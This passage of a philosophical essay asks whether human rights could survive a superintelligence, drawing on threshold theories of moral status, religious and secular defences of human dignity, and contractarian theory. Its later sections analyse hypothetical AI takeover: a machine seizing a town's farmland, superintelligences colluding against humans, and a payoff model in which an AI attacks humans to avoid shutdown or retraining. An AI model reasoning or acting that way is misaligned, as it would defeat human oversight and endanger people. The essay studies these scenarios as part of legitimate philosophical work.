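On Rawls's view, a being has equal standing if it can live with others on fair terms, which an ordinary adult can do and Arneson's creature can't. A superintelligence with a sense of justice could do this too, perhaps flawlessly, but doing it better than humans would not give it higher standing. Griffin can say the same about the ability to run one's own life.

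This answer works less well if the capacity is supposed to be valuable in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the capacity to value things as a possible basis for status. If that capacity is what makes people matter, a being that can value many more things, and value them more fully, would seem to matter more. So the threshold view is easier to defend when the threshold is tied to a role that someone can completely fill.

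Carter instead argues that respect requires treating persons as "opaque", which means that once someone is above the threshold, others should deal with her as an agent on the basis of her outward conduct and refuse to grade her underlying abilities. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar share this concern. They ask readers to imagine having to pass a test of their sense of justice before being allowed to vote, which would be insulting even if nearly everyone passed.

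Carter's answer holds up better than Kagan's against a machine that can measure minds accurately, because Carter objects that grading people intrudes on them, which it does even when the grades are correct.

A believer in the scalar view could reply that Carter assumes what he needs to prove. If status rises with ability, refusing to look at people's abilities means refusing to find out what they are due. Carter partly accepts this, since he does not think people discover equal status by inspecting one another. In his later restatement, societies construct status, and they ought to base it on the range property and not directly on the underlying abilities. That is a reasonable basis for rights among humans, who have to share institutions, but it is less clear why a being outside those institutions should see people in the same way.

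The alternative view, that status rises with sentience, also has a serious drawback, since it ranks people as well as machines. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that a machine more sentient than humans would rank highest, and a person with a dulled capacity for pleasure and pain would rank below other people. They call that result "ghastly". Much of the case for the threshold view is that it avoids such conclusions.

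### Where the line falls

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) examines a separate complaint about where the threshold is set. Suppose full status begins at degree 5 of some capacity. A being at 5 then has full status and a being at 4.9 does not, but such a small difference does not seem to justify this. The complaint would stand even if everyone agreed on which capacity matters and on ignoring differences above 5.

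Buchanan, Carter and others reply that the line is only vague. Some people are clearly tall and others clearly aren't, even though no exact height makes a person tall. The paper rejects this reply, arguing that a vague zone must have edges of its own, so the same question arises about a being just inside the zone and another just outside. It also argues that vagueness is tolerable only when little depends on it. If parents tell their children to play outside until dark, a few disputed minutes do no harm, but which side of the moral line a being falls on could determine whether others may kill it.

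The point about edges is open to dispute, because many philosophers of vagueness deny that vague zones have sharp edges. It may be as unclear where borderline cases of tallness begin as where tallness itself begins. The point about stakes is stronger and does not depend on the point about edges.

Another way to avoid the complaint is to find a property that does not come in degrees. Water cools gradually but freezes at a definite point. Physics explains why it freezes at that point, and the rules of an exam explain why a certain mark is a pass. But no law of nature determines where personhood begins, and if societies settled this by convention, the convention could reflect their prejudices. Rawls's circle does not help, since someone still has to decide how large to draw it. Even being alive, which seems all-or-nothing, depends on simpler features such as reproducing and adapting to the environment,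 and it is unclear why one set of these features is enough and a slightly different set is not.

Kagan responds that any autonomy at all gives a being some standing. But autonomy depends on memory, understanding and other abilities that come in degrees, and nobody has a principled account of how much of them a being needs to have even minimal autonomy. Kagan's approach also brings back earlier problems. If every autonomous being has the same status, Arneson's creature is everyone's equal, and if status rises with autonomy, people are not equal to one another.

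The paper concludes that theories of moral status need thresholds, that these thresholds are arbitrary, and that much less should therefore depend on them. It calls this the "moderate discontinuity view". Beings just above a threshold may have a somewhat higher status than beings just below it, but any large difference in status must come from how far beings are from the threshold. In the paper's example, a dolphin is at degree 4, a three-year-old at 6 and an adult at 10, with the threshold at 5. A theory with a steep jump might give the dolphin a status of 4 and the child a status of 10. On the moderate view, the child's interests might count twice as much as the dolphin's, but not many times as much.

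This creates a dilemma for people who believe both that all persons are equal and that persons are far superior to animals. If the child is only moderately above the dolphin, then either the adult is too, or the adult has a higher status than the child. Since hardly anyone will give up the equality of persons, the paper rejects their great superiority over animals. On this view, modest medical improvements or entertainment could not justify harming dolphins or great apes.

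The argument that a superintelligence would end human rights assumes that humans have those rights only because they are superior. If the dilemma is sound, equal rights for all persons are incompatible with great superiority over the animals closest to them. People would not have to lose any protection, because raising the status of dolphins could close the gap. Kant and Waldron, who both gave human beings a special dignity, would have to accept that this dignity is less distinctive. Some readers will find it easier to believe that a small difference can sometimes have large moral consequences than that a dolphin's life counts for half as much as a toddler's. They can keep the steep jump in status, but they then need to explain why it occurs where it does.

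### A second line above humans

A threshold theory can have more than one threshold, as Agar's does, so a superintelligence might still cross one that no human reaches. Terrill makes the stronger claim that people who rank persons above animals on grounds of respect must also accept a higher threshold for radically enhanced persons.

Buchanan replies to DeGrazia that morally gifted post-persons would be more admirable than ordinary people but would not have a higher status. This fits how people treat one another now, since someone can think her neighbour is a much better person than she is without thinking he has a stronger right to life. The idea of a role also supports Buchanan. If full status belongs to everyone who can fill the role of living with others on fair terms, a second, higher threshold would need another role that humans can't fill, and a reason why filling it should make a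 being matter more. Nobody has described such a role. A second threshold could still exist, since humans might be unable to understand what it consisted in, as Agar suggested, but there is little reason to believe in one.

The moderate discontinuity view also limits how far a second line could raise a superintelligence above people, although the paper does not discuss this. Suppose there were another line at degree 100. A person at 99 would have the same status as every other person, and a being at 101 could be only moderately above her. If status then stayed level, a superintelligence at 1,000 would also be only moderately above her, and so above everyone in the town. It could be far above them only if status started rising again after 100. Someone would then have to explain why differences that do not matter between 5 and 100 begin to matter at 101.

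A higher status might also give the machine only extra protection. People would have to save it first in a shipwreck, for instance, but it would have no more right to kill them than before. Its higher status would endanger human rights only if it also weakened the protections humans have, which would need a separate argument.

### Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities

A newborn cannot set ends, answer for its conduct or propose fair terms of cooperation, and some adults may never be able to. Human rights are supposed to belong to them too. This is the most serious problem for threshold views based on reason, and it does not depend on superintelligence.

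Philosophers disagree about how many people this problem concerns. Eva Kittay sees no reason to assume that any human being entirely lacks the relevant capacities. Jeff McMahan thinks that some almost certainly do, because the minds of fetuses and infants develop gradually and some people's development must have stopped too early. Tests can easily miss abilities that a person does not express in words. But the problem does not depend on how many people lack these capacities. Scientists perform painful and sometimes lethal experiments on primates, and almost everyone would be horrified if they did the same to a human being who understood no more than the primates did. Even if mental capacities explain most people's special protection, they do not seem to explain this difference.

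Griffin accepted that infants and people with the most severe mental disabilities do not have human rights in his sense, although he thought that others have weighty duties towards them. He also thought that children acquire these rights in stages as they become able to choose. His position is consistent, but it means that not every human being has human rights.

Rawls tried to include children by counting the capacity for moral personality whether or not it has developed, and he left the hardest cases of disability for later. The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that the potential to become something does not give someone the rights that come with being it. A potential president of the United States, for example, has no claim to command the army. Potential still matters. Schools give extra music lessons to children who could become musicians, and adults would wrong children by failing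 to prepare them to vote. But these are reasons to help someone develop an ability, not to treat her as if she already had it. Potential also cannot give equal standing to people who never had it.

Other philosophers set a lower threshold, such as the capacity to care about something, to give and receive love, or to communicate in a minimal way. Regan's criterion, being a subject-of-a-life, is lower still. These proposals include many more humans, but they also include many animals and probably still exclude some humans.

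Thomas Scanlon suggested that trustees could represent people who cannot reason for themselves by asking which principles those people could reasonably reject if they could understand the question. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis compared such a trustee to a prosthesis that carries out part of someone's thinking for her. It is not clear how the thinking could still be hers if the trustee did all of it, or why a chimpanzee could not have a trustee too.

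The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a more cautious approach, which presumes that every human being has full status and never allows evidence against it. People have often underestimated those with cognitive disabilities, and wrongly denying someone full status would be a terrible mistake. But if the possibility of error is the only reason for the presumption, better tests would remove that reason, and excluding some people would then count as moral progress. If a superintelligence could establish beyond doubt what was going on in every mind, a presumption based on ignorance would lose its justification.

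A better reason for the presumption is that treating someone as a person can help her become one. People who work with cognitively disabled people report discerning more of their wishes and moods as they spend more time with them. People who receive speech, touch and attention as members of a moral community also develop in ways that they otherwise would not, and a test of their present abilities would not measure that. But such treatment may not help everyone. Most people believe that a woman whose abilities would never develop, whatever anyone did, still has a right not to be a subject in a lethal experiment. If she has that right as fully as anyone else, it must rest on something other than her abilities.

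## The view that being human is enough

The simplest explanation of the woman's right is that she is a human being. On this view, nobody has to be able to reason, care or communicate to have human rights. The usual definition of human rights seems to mean this, and the arrival of a superintelligence would not make anyone less human. It is harder to say why being human should matter so much. Religious and secular defenders give different reasons, and the reason given affects whether a nonhuman would have to agree.

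### The image of God

According to Genesis, God made human beings in his own image, and many Jews and Christians take this to mean that every human life has a special worth. In *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, which is responsible for Catholic teaching, states that every person has infinite dignity whatever their circumstances.

The Dicastery calls this dignity "ontological", meaning that people have it simply by existing, and distinguishes it from three other senses of the word. A man who tortures prisoners has lost his moral dignity. A family without enough to eat lacks social dignity, because no human being should have to live that way. Someone who has everything she needs but no peace or hope may feel that her life lacks existential dignity. All of them still have their full ontological dignity, so the Dicastery opposes torturing or executing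 even people who have committed terrible crimes.

The Dicastery also rejects the threshold view. Some people prefer to speak of the dignity of "persons", meaning beings who can reason, which would exclude unborn children and some people with mental disabilities. The Dicastery replies that the only requirement for dignity is belonging to the human species. If others granted people dignity for their abilities, others could also withdraw it. This shows why a dignity that depends on nobody's judgement would be good to have, but not that anyone has it. To show that, the Dicastery relies mainly on the claim that God wills, creates and loves each person.

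The Dicastery still gives reason a role, because it accepts the classical definition of a person as an "individual substance of a rational nature". It holds that an unconscious patient keeps this nature even while she cannot use it, so her personhood depends on the kind of being she is. Anyone who accepted Feinberg's objection to rights based on potential will probably doubt this too, because the definition relies on abilities that other members of her kind have. But the Dicastery also holds that the image of God does not consist in intellectual ability, so a believer does not need the argument from kinds.

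This tradition has long accepted that some minds are superior to human ones. Psalm 8, which the International Theological Commission quotes in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), describes human beings as "a little lower than the angels" and yet crowned with glory. Theologians who thought that angels understood far more than any human did not conclude that human lives had little value.

Catholic texts sometimes rank humans very high. The Second Vatican Council wrote that the human person "stands above all things", and Pope Leo XIV wrote in the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed" (quoted in Cakirtekin 2026, *Pope Leo calls for vigilant approach to artificial intelligence*). But the Catholic account derives this rank from human dignity, and the argument from superiority requires the reverse. The Commission describes dignity as a free gift that people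 neither construct nor acquire, which implies that they would not lose it if a more intelligent being appeared.

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and Dicastery for Culture and Education, mentions the fear that superintelligence could one day "eclipse the human person" and contains two answers to it. The first is that human intelligence involves the whole person, including body, relationships and conscience, while a machine's intelligence is only an ability to perform tasks. The second is that a person's worth does not depend on skills or cognitive achievements. The first answer relies on an uncertain prediction about what machines will never be able to do, and the note itself claims only that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. The second would hold even if a machine had everything that a human mind has.

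### Fellow human beings

Secular philosophers who think that being human matters in itself often appeal to fellowship. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) discusses several of them, including Cora Diamond, Raimond Gaita and Elizabeth Anderson. They treat "human being" as a moral idea that people acquire by living with one another, and not just as a biological label. One of Diamond's examples is that we don't eat our dead. A dead man can neither think nor suffer, so his capacities do not explain why it would be wrong to eat him. Jeff McMahan, who thinks that how we treat a being should depend on its individual characteristics, admits that this custom is hard to justify on his approach, and asks whether that is a problem for the approach or for the custom.

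Anderson points out that a child has a right to learn a language, while even a chimpanzee clever enough to learn one does not. Shared human nature might explain the difference. A child who never learns to communicate misses most of what a human life has to offer, but a chimpanzee can live a full chimpanzee life without language. This is a good explanation of rights to things that human lives in particular require, such as education, but a worse one of the right to life, since a chimpanzee needs to stay alive as much as a child does.

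### Williams on cosmic importance

The moral philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known secular defence of favouring humans in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He begins with the old belief that humans matter to the universe. Some Renaissance writers praised humans as the most perfect beings in creation. Martin Luther thought they were wretched and fallen, but that their fall was of the greatest importance because God cared about it so much. Later, Bertrand Russell stressed how tiny and short-lived humans are in a vast universe. Williams suspects that Russell was making the same mistake, because saying that humans have almost no cosmic importance still places them on a cosmic scale, and if no such scale exists, they can't rank either low or high on it.

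Humans are still important from a human point of view. When rescuers hear that human beings are in a burning building, they do everything they can to get them out, without first asking what those people can do. Some critics assume that the rescuers must believe humans are more important than other animals in absolute terms. Williams replies that the rescuers need only believe that humans are more important *to us*.

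If Williams is right, people can believe in human rights without assuming, as Risse suspected they do, that humans hold the top place in the universe. On his view, humans never held that place, so a superintelligence could not take it from them. It might look down on people, but that would be only its own point of view.

### The charge of speciesism

Critics such as the philosopher Peter Singer call this preference for humans "speciesism", by analogy with racism and sexism. "He's white" is a terrible reason for giving someone a job, and "she's human" seems to be a reason of the same form.

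Williams answers that few racists relied on this bare reason. At first they discriminated without explaining themselves. When they had to justify it, they claimed that black people were intellectually or morally weak. These claims looked relevant but were false, and racists believed them because they helped to keep the system going. People who favour humans do so openly and usually offer no further reason. They could mention language or technology, but it is hard to see how these would justify using insecticide, unless it is simply better for the world to contain human culture than to contain insects. That argument would bring back the cosmic scale, and Williams also thinks insects are wonderful.

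Singer would rather base the wrongness of killing on features such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why those features are relevant and being human is not. People value rationality, but they also value being human.

Williams also argues that women and black people could speak for themselves, so a white man who thought the only question was how "we" should treat "them" was already prejudiced. But he thinks that is the only question there could be about other animals, because they cannot ask for a justification or understand one. A superintelligence could do both, so this part of the defence would not work against it.

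Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist, objected in 2010 that racists could have behaved just as Williams says humanists do, saying "he's one of us" and giving no further reason. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and that a fact about people can be fundamental even if it could have been otherwise. Grau's reply is fair to Williams, who admits that the difference between racists and humanists does not prove that favouring humans is no prejudice. But a racist who gave no bad excuses would be no better than one who did, so the absence of such excuses cannot make loyalty to humanity acceptable.

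Ned Hettinger, in the teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, asks why this loyalty should need no justification when other kinds of partiality do. Hettinger also doubts that Williams's critics need a cosmic point of view, since a person can judge from an ordinary human one that humans are not more important than other animals, or that suffering is bad wherever it occurs. Grau concedes part of this. He thinks Williams has no real argument against someone who values rationality but not humanity, except that this person's values have no firmer foundation than Williams's own. That reply may show that favouring humans is not irrational, but it does not show that everybody has to favour them.

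Savulescu's most persistent complaint is that species membership is arbitrary, since it comes down to chromosomes or who can breed with whom. He imagines people discovering that half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon. They probably wouldn't mind much, which suggests that they never cared about species. Grau answers that they would still regard their silicon neighbours as human, because the everyday idea of a human does not depend on what biologists find in the cells.

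This is a good answer, but it makes the boundary of humanity less secure. If silicon neighbours are human because they share a life with everyone else, a friendly machine might eventually qualify too. More worryingly, people have often failed to see a shared life with those they enslaved. The biological idea includes enslaved people whatever their owners feel. That is an advantage for an account of universal rights, but it also invites Savulescu's complaint. The everyday idea avoids that complaint but depends on people applying it properly.

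### The benevolent aliens

Utilitarians such as Singer often test moral judgements by asking what an impartial and fully informed observer would want. Williams replies that, if we take this idea seriously, an observer who felt all the world's suffering as vividly as its own would be in an unendurable nightmare, and anyone who acted on that experience would annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu both object that the observer would feel the world's happiness too. Grau doubts that happiness would be much consolation, and thinks no sane and decent person could bear to take on so much pain.

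Perhaps no person could register every pain on earth without going mad, but the observer in the model need not be a person. A superintelligence might be able to do it, and if it could, it would be fair to ask whether humans should defer to it. Williams's last thought experiment raises much the same question about aliens.

Williams asks readers to imagine alien visitors who are benevolent, reasonable, and better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's own species or culture leads to conflict, so they propose to painlessly rid people of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Hostile aliens would be an easy case, since people would just defend themselves.

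Some humans would want to cooperate, and Williams calls them collaborators. Others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". Williams thinks we would understand the slogan at once, because it appeals to a loyalty we already have. Nobody needs to state this loyalty in ordinary life, since no other creature can appeal to its own species in reply.

Williams then imagines these wise and fair-minded aliens deciding that human prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Collaborators who accept only principles that humans and aliens share might have to agree, and if they hesitated, they could not be sure that their hesitation was not another selfish prejudice. Williams writes that "Which side are you on?" is then the only question left.

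Singer replied that he would be on "the side that does what is right". He thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever need to remove humanity, but if that were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he would reject what he calls the tribal instinct to resist. Savulescu allows people to resist out of self-interest, even where morality might require them to give up their lives. He also says there might be reason to save or create vastly superior beings rather than continue the human line.

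Grau prefers Singer's answer because it is at least direct. Williams wanted to know whether resistance could be *morally* justified without loyalty to humanity, and Savulescu's appeal to self-interest does not address that. Grau thinks the two sides have different sensibilities that argument may never reconcile. Some philosophers revise their attachments when they conflict with a theory, while others take a strong enough attachment as evidence against the theory.

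The farmland case does not require anyone to choose between Singer and Williams. The machine that takes the land is neither benevolent nor fair-minded, so Singer would surely side with the town. Williams's story is more relevant to a superintelligence that cared about everyone's welfare and concluded that the world would be better without people.

### Loyalty on the farmland

On the view that being human is enough, all residents of the town have human rights to the same degree, including newborn babies and people whose rights are in doubt under capacity accounts.

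This view also changes what other people should do. On the scalar view, a government might have to help the machine clear the fields if the machine's status were high enough. Loyalty to humanity gives officials a reason to side with the town, however impressive the machine is. Grau's version of the view does not settle whether that reason is strong enough, because he claims only that being human counts, not how much, and he allows that a non-human could sometimes have equal or higher status. Human rights need a stronger claim, since a right not to starve gives little protection if any being with high enough status can outweigh it.

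The machine, however, isn't human, so it betrays no one by taking the land. Williams takes a similar view of aliens who wanted to eat people. He thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights, and quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner on being attacked by a tiger: "I defend against him not my right, but myself." The townspeople could fight for their land in the same way, and other humans would have good reason to help them. But humans' loyalty to one another would not give the townspeople a claim-right against the machine.

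On Williams's general account of reasons, someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to do it from motivations they already have. These can include loyalties and emotional attachments as well as desires, so a selfish person can often find a reason to help others by thinking harder. An indifferent superintelligence might have no suitable motivation, and so no reason to care about humanity. Savulescu rejects this account and thinks that the badness of pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it. Grau answers that if there are reasons of that sort, there could also be one to care about humanity. That is possible, but loyalty would then no longer explain the reason to care about humanity.

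A superintelligence might have loyalties of its own. If people may favour humans because humans are their own kind, it seems that a machine may favour machines for the same reason. But loyalty has limits. A father may spend his savings on his daughter and not on the girl next door, but he may not steal that girl's dinner, because she has claims of her own that do not come from his love for his daughter. In the same way, loyalty to other machines might allow a superintelligence to rescue them first without allowing it to starve a town on their behalf. If the townspeople have similar claims against a machine, those claims must also come from something other than fellowship.

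### What a machine would have to recognise

The religious account seems to provide this. The Dicastery holds that a person has dignity before anyone recognises it, so it does not matter whether the observer is a relative, a stranger or a machine. A superintelligence that gave the townspeople no weight would be mistaken about what they are, and loyalty to other machines would not excuse the mistake.

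The Dicastery adds that human dignity is "fully recognizable even by reason alone". If so, a superintelligence ought to recognise it very easily. But the Dicastery says the Church's teaching rests on three convictions: that God made humans in his image, that Christ became human, and that God calls people to eternal communion with him. These are matters of faith. Without them, the claim that every human has infinite dignity needs another defence, and is again open to the charge that species is arbitrary. A believer can answer that God's love singles out every human being. A critic may then ask why God loves humans in particular, and if the answer is that they can reason or love, dignity depends on capacities again. It would be better to reply that love does not need to be earned, which is how most parents think about their children.

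Human beings may also be able to recognise one another's dignity in a way that a machine cannot. *Magnifica Humanitas*, as quoted in the National Catholic Register's *Human Dignity and Human Frailty at the Heart of 'Magnifica Humanitas'*, connects people's ability to recognise every person's dignity with their own experience of vulnerability, suffering and failure. A superintelligence that had never been ill or afraid could read everything written about such experiences, but it would have none of its own to draw on.

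Recognising human dignity would not be enough to make a superintelligence respect it. The Dicastery itself observes that human beings often prefer evil to good, and in Christian tradition the devil is far more intelligent than any human but no kinder.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* raises a further problem. It states that humans, unlike machines, are moral agents because they have a conscience and decide freely. The machine on the farmland would then have no duties, so it could not violate the residents' dignity. A believer might reply that this describes present machines and that a future one could be a moral agent. Such a machine would owe the residents respect whether or not it cared about them, but only if the religious claims about human beings are true.

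## The view that rights come from agreement

The accounts so far base human rights on people's minds, their species or their relation to God. Another tradition bases them on what people would agree to. Two farmers who share a well would each like to take all the water, but both do better if they agree on a schedule than if they fight. Each therefore has a reason to accept a schedule, and grounds for complaint if the other breaks it. Perhaps the rules against murder and theft are agreements of this kind, and a right is what someone can claim under them.

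The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* distinguishes two versions of this idea. Contractarians base moral rules on mutual advantage. Contractualists think people owe one another respect, so moral rules must be justifiable to everyone they affect. If one farmer is much stronger than the other, a contractarian has to ask whether the stronger farmer still gains anything from the schedule. A contractualist asks whether she can justify taking the water, and her greater strength is a weak justification.

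The contractarian Jan Narveson gave two reasons for accepting morality: other people can hurt us, and we can gain by cooperating with them. A superintelligence might have neither reason to accept rules that protect humans.

### Rough equality

In the chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) on life without government, Thomas Hobbes thought people are by nature roughly equal in body and even more equal in mind. He pointed out that the weakest man can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. So nobody is safe alone, and everyone has a reason to give up attacking others if the rest will do the same. Hobbes held that until a common power enforces the rules, nothing people do to one another is unjust.

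A superintelligence would upset both kinds of equality. Hobbes had already considered one irresistible being, God. In *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, a later chapter of *Leviathan*, he argued that everyone originally had a right to rule everyone else and gave it up only because nobody could enforce it. A man of "Power Irresistible" would have had no reason to give it up. Hobbes even based God's right to make people suffer on power alone, and cited Job, who suffered although he was innocent.

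For Hobbes, an irresistible ruler's right to rule is a freedom the ruler never bargained away, much like what Hohfeld called a privilege. It does not mean that the ruler deserves to rule. But if the machine on the farmland were irresistible, it would have that freedom too, and the townspeople would have no claim against it.

David Hume reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argued that rules of justice, by which he mainly meant rules about property and promises, exist because they are useful. He thought that people who had more of everything than they could want would never have invented property, and that after a shipwreck people may grab whatever will save them. He then imagined creatures living among humans that could reason but were too weak in body and mind to resist or to make anyone feel their resentment.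 Humans would be "bound, by the laws of humanity, to give gentle usage to these creatures", but would owe them no justice. The creatures could own nothing, because humans could take whatever they liked.

In *Hume on Resentment*, the philosopher Annette Baier observed that Hume describes this relationship in social-sounding terms, such as command, obedience and possession, but denies that it is a society. A society in his sense requires rough equals, whose interests all help shape the rules.

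The townspeople would be in the position of Hume's weak creatures, but worse off, because gentle treatment depends on compassion and an indifferent machine has none.

Still, Hume's condition is demanding. The creatures must be incapable of *all* resistance, and people have often been too quick to assume that others are. Hume wrote that Europeans' superiority had "tempted" them to imagine that American Indians were in this position, and that they then threw off justice and even humanity. He added that men in many nations kept women in something like slavery, but that women could usually break up the men's alliance. A town that can still cut the machine's cables is not yet helpless in Hume's sense. His account is disturbing because, as a matter of justice, it faults the Europeans only for misjudging the Indians' power. If the Indians really had been unable to resist, the Europeans would have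 owed them only kindness.

### Gauthier's bar on taking

The philosopher David Gauthier developed the most complete modern theory of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to show that people with no concern for one another would still have reason to be moral. The obstacle is that each party to an agreement does best by cheating while the others keep their word, so all of them cheat and all end up worse off. Gauthier argued that a rational person would become someone who keeps agreements with others disposed to do the same, because such people can make deals that cheats cannot.

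Gauthier also needed to say which deals are fair. In a 2013 revision, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared what each party gains with the most it could have gained from cooperating. If the machine could gain at most 2 units by working with the town, and a deal gives it 1, its proportionate gain is one half. He favoured the deal in which the smallest proportionate gain is as large as possible, so the machine could not leave the town with a tenth of its possible gain if another deal gave both sides half.

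The terms people agree to depend heavily on where bargaining starts. Suppose the machine seizes the fields, then offers the residents some of the wheat in return for work, and they accept because they are starving. Gauthier ruled out such bargains with a proviso that nobody may improve their own position by worsening someone else's and then bargain from there. He adapted it from John Locke's requirement that people who take land leave "enough, and as good" for others. The economist James Buchanan instead let bargaining start from whatever people held after a period without cooperation, and John Harsanyi let it start from what they could threaten to do.

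Gauthier gives two reasons why self-interested parties would accept the proviso. First, people who have been robbed will stop cooperating as soon as the robber stops watching. *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), a blog post on the book, quotes him speaking for such a victim: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." Second, according to *Gauthier and Nozick on Property*, he argues that rewarding one predator invites others to seize things before they negotiate. That paper grants that rational people would refuse to bargain from a coercive starting point, but it doubts that they would therefore accept the distribution Gauthier preferred.

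Other critics think Gauthier assumed the rights he was trying to explain. Lehning, in *Right Constraints?*, notes that the parties to Gauthier's agreement start with rights rather than bargaining over them. *Providing for Rights* likewise traces the proviso to natural rights theory, since bargaining starts from the position people would be in if they had never violated one another's rights. If these critics are right, the townspeople own their fields before anyone agrees, and the agreement does not explain why they own them.

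Gauthier could insist that the proviso rests on self-interest. The proviso would then apply only to parties that need willing cooperation, so it would not apply to a machine that could watch every worker or do without workers.

### The price of breaking an agreement

An example with invented numbers illustrates the contractarian position. A superintelligence would end up with 100 units of whatever it values if it left people alone, 101 if it traded with them, and 109 if it took everything they have. Taking beats trading by 8 units, so the superintelligence would keep an agreement only if it expected to lose more than 8 units by taking.

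The townspeople might make taking worth less to the machine than trading if they fight back. If there is a 10% chance that they destroy equipment worth 60, the machine's expected loss is 6. Damage to the things it was trying to seize adds 3, for a total of 9. This lowers the value of taking from 109 to 100, so the machine trades. But if it moves its equipment underground and halves the chance of losing it, the total expected loss falls to 6. Taking is then worth 103, and the machine no longer has a reason to keep the agreement.

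People might also be hard to replace. The figure of 109 assumes that the machine can run everything it seizes. If only human engineers understand the power stations, the machine might lose 9 to breakdowns after driving them out. That protection lasts until robots learn the work. Other superintelligences might also trade with the town, or refuse to deal with a machine known to break agreements. If the machine would lose 10 without their business, it will keep its agreement with the town unless it outgrows its rivals or persuades them to join in.

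These losses add up, which can make a fragile peace look solid. If resistance accounts for a loss of 4, rivals for 3 and the need for human work for 3, taking brings a total loss of 10. When robots take over the work, the total drops to 7 and the agreement collapses, although people can still fight as well as before and the rivals still object.

Trade makes little difference here. If taking costs more than 9, the machine would rather leave people alone even if they had nothing to sell, so trade changes its choice only when the cost is between 8 and 9. A being that does almost as well without people has very little reason to spare them in order to trade.

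Contractarians hold that rules have authority over a machine only if it has reason to accept them. A machine that no longer gains from the agreement loses that reason, so the rules no longer bind it. On this view, it violates nobody's rights if it takes people's fields.

Intelligence matters to this result only as a source of power. A superintelligence confined to a building where people could cut the electricity would have strong reasons to bargain, while an unintelligent creature that nobody could stop would have none. But as long as people could shut the superintelligence off, they might have little reason to accept rules that protected it.

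### Agreements among superintelligences

Several superintelligences might threaten one another as people do in Hobbes's state of nature. Risse suggests that they could then accept a shared authority, but thinks it unclear whether humans would benefit.

Machines that can make agreements with one another might well use them to exploit people. In the example, the property taken from people is worth 9 units. Two machines could agree to take 4.5 each, which is still much more than the 1 unit from trade. Human history offers precedents. In *The Racial Contract* (1997), the philosopher Charles Mills argued that white people had made an actual, though often unspoken, agreement to dominate everyone else. Carole Pateman had earlier argued something similar about men and women. The parties to such an agreement may deal honestly with one another, which makes them better at exploiting outsiders.

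A contractarian argument about pets offers a more hopeful possibility. In the argument, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she also promises not to harm his dog, Rosko. If she accepts, she has a duty to Bob and, on this argument, to Rosko as well, although Rosko cannot negotiate. A superintelligence that cared about people could set the same condition for an indifferent one, giving people protection they could never have won for themselves. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such arrangements last only as long as Bob keeps caring about Rosko and does not find something he wants more.

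An indifferent machine that expected a stronger one to appear someday might also want the strong to follow a rule of sparing the weak. But following the rule itself would not make the stronger machine follow it, unless that machine also feared being overtaken. A machine that was sure of remaining the strongest would have no use for the rule.

### Property and contract rights for AI systems

If peace depends on what each side stands to gain from it, one could try to increase those gains. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage it. Corporations already have these rights. The proposal does not depend on whether AI systems can suffer or matter morally, because its purpose is to keep humans safe.

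Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, begin with the situation under present law. An AI system belongs to its owner, who may delete or retrain it if its goals turn out to be wrong. A capable system would therefore have a reason to disable humans before they disabled it. Their model gives these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
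| **The AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

"Attack" includes shutting the system down. Whatever one side does, the other gets more by attacking, so both attack and receive 1,000, although they could have received 3,000.

A bare promise not to delete AI systems would probably not help. Humans would have to make obedience worth more than 1,000 to the AI, or it would rebel. They would also have to keep more than 3,000 themselves, or they would rather leave the AI alone. Both conditions can be met if a one-sided attack yields 5,000 to divide, but not if it yields only 3,999. The AI would also have grounds to doubt the promise, since everything it received would reduce what humans kept.

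Trade is different because both sides gain. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce that contract, but it could not enforce a treaty against all-out war because the loser would not survive to bring a case. In the model, each completed deal gives each side a payoff of 3, while an attack ends trade permanently. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from a successful attack.

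That calculation gives a payoff in the distant future the same weight as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later payoffs would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but this is true only if the discount is tiny. If payoffs lose 1% of their value with each successive deal, even endless trade is worth no more than 300. It is worth more than the 5,000 prize for attacking only if the loss is below 0.06% per deal. Machines that made a deal every few seconds might discount that little from one deal to the next. The model also keeps the prize fixed however rich trade has made the humans, although greater wealth would usually make them more tempting to attack.

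Trade also does not remove the danger of a war that neither side wants. A party that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. Salib and Goldstein recognise this, and recommend granting the rights before AI systems are dangerous, as evidence that humans intend to trade.

Economists commonly argue that people could still have something to sell to a being that did everything better than they did. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays an accountant $300. An AI that cared only about finding prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers for the same reason.

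This depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of advanced computer chips, it can gain by hiring people, who do not need chips to live. If it is short of energy, every meal and heated house uses up something it wants, and Salib and Goldstein accept that its best course would be to seize the power supply and let people starve. The farmland example resembles the energy case, because the AI wants the land and the residents can't work for the AI without the food grown there.

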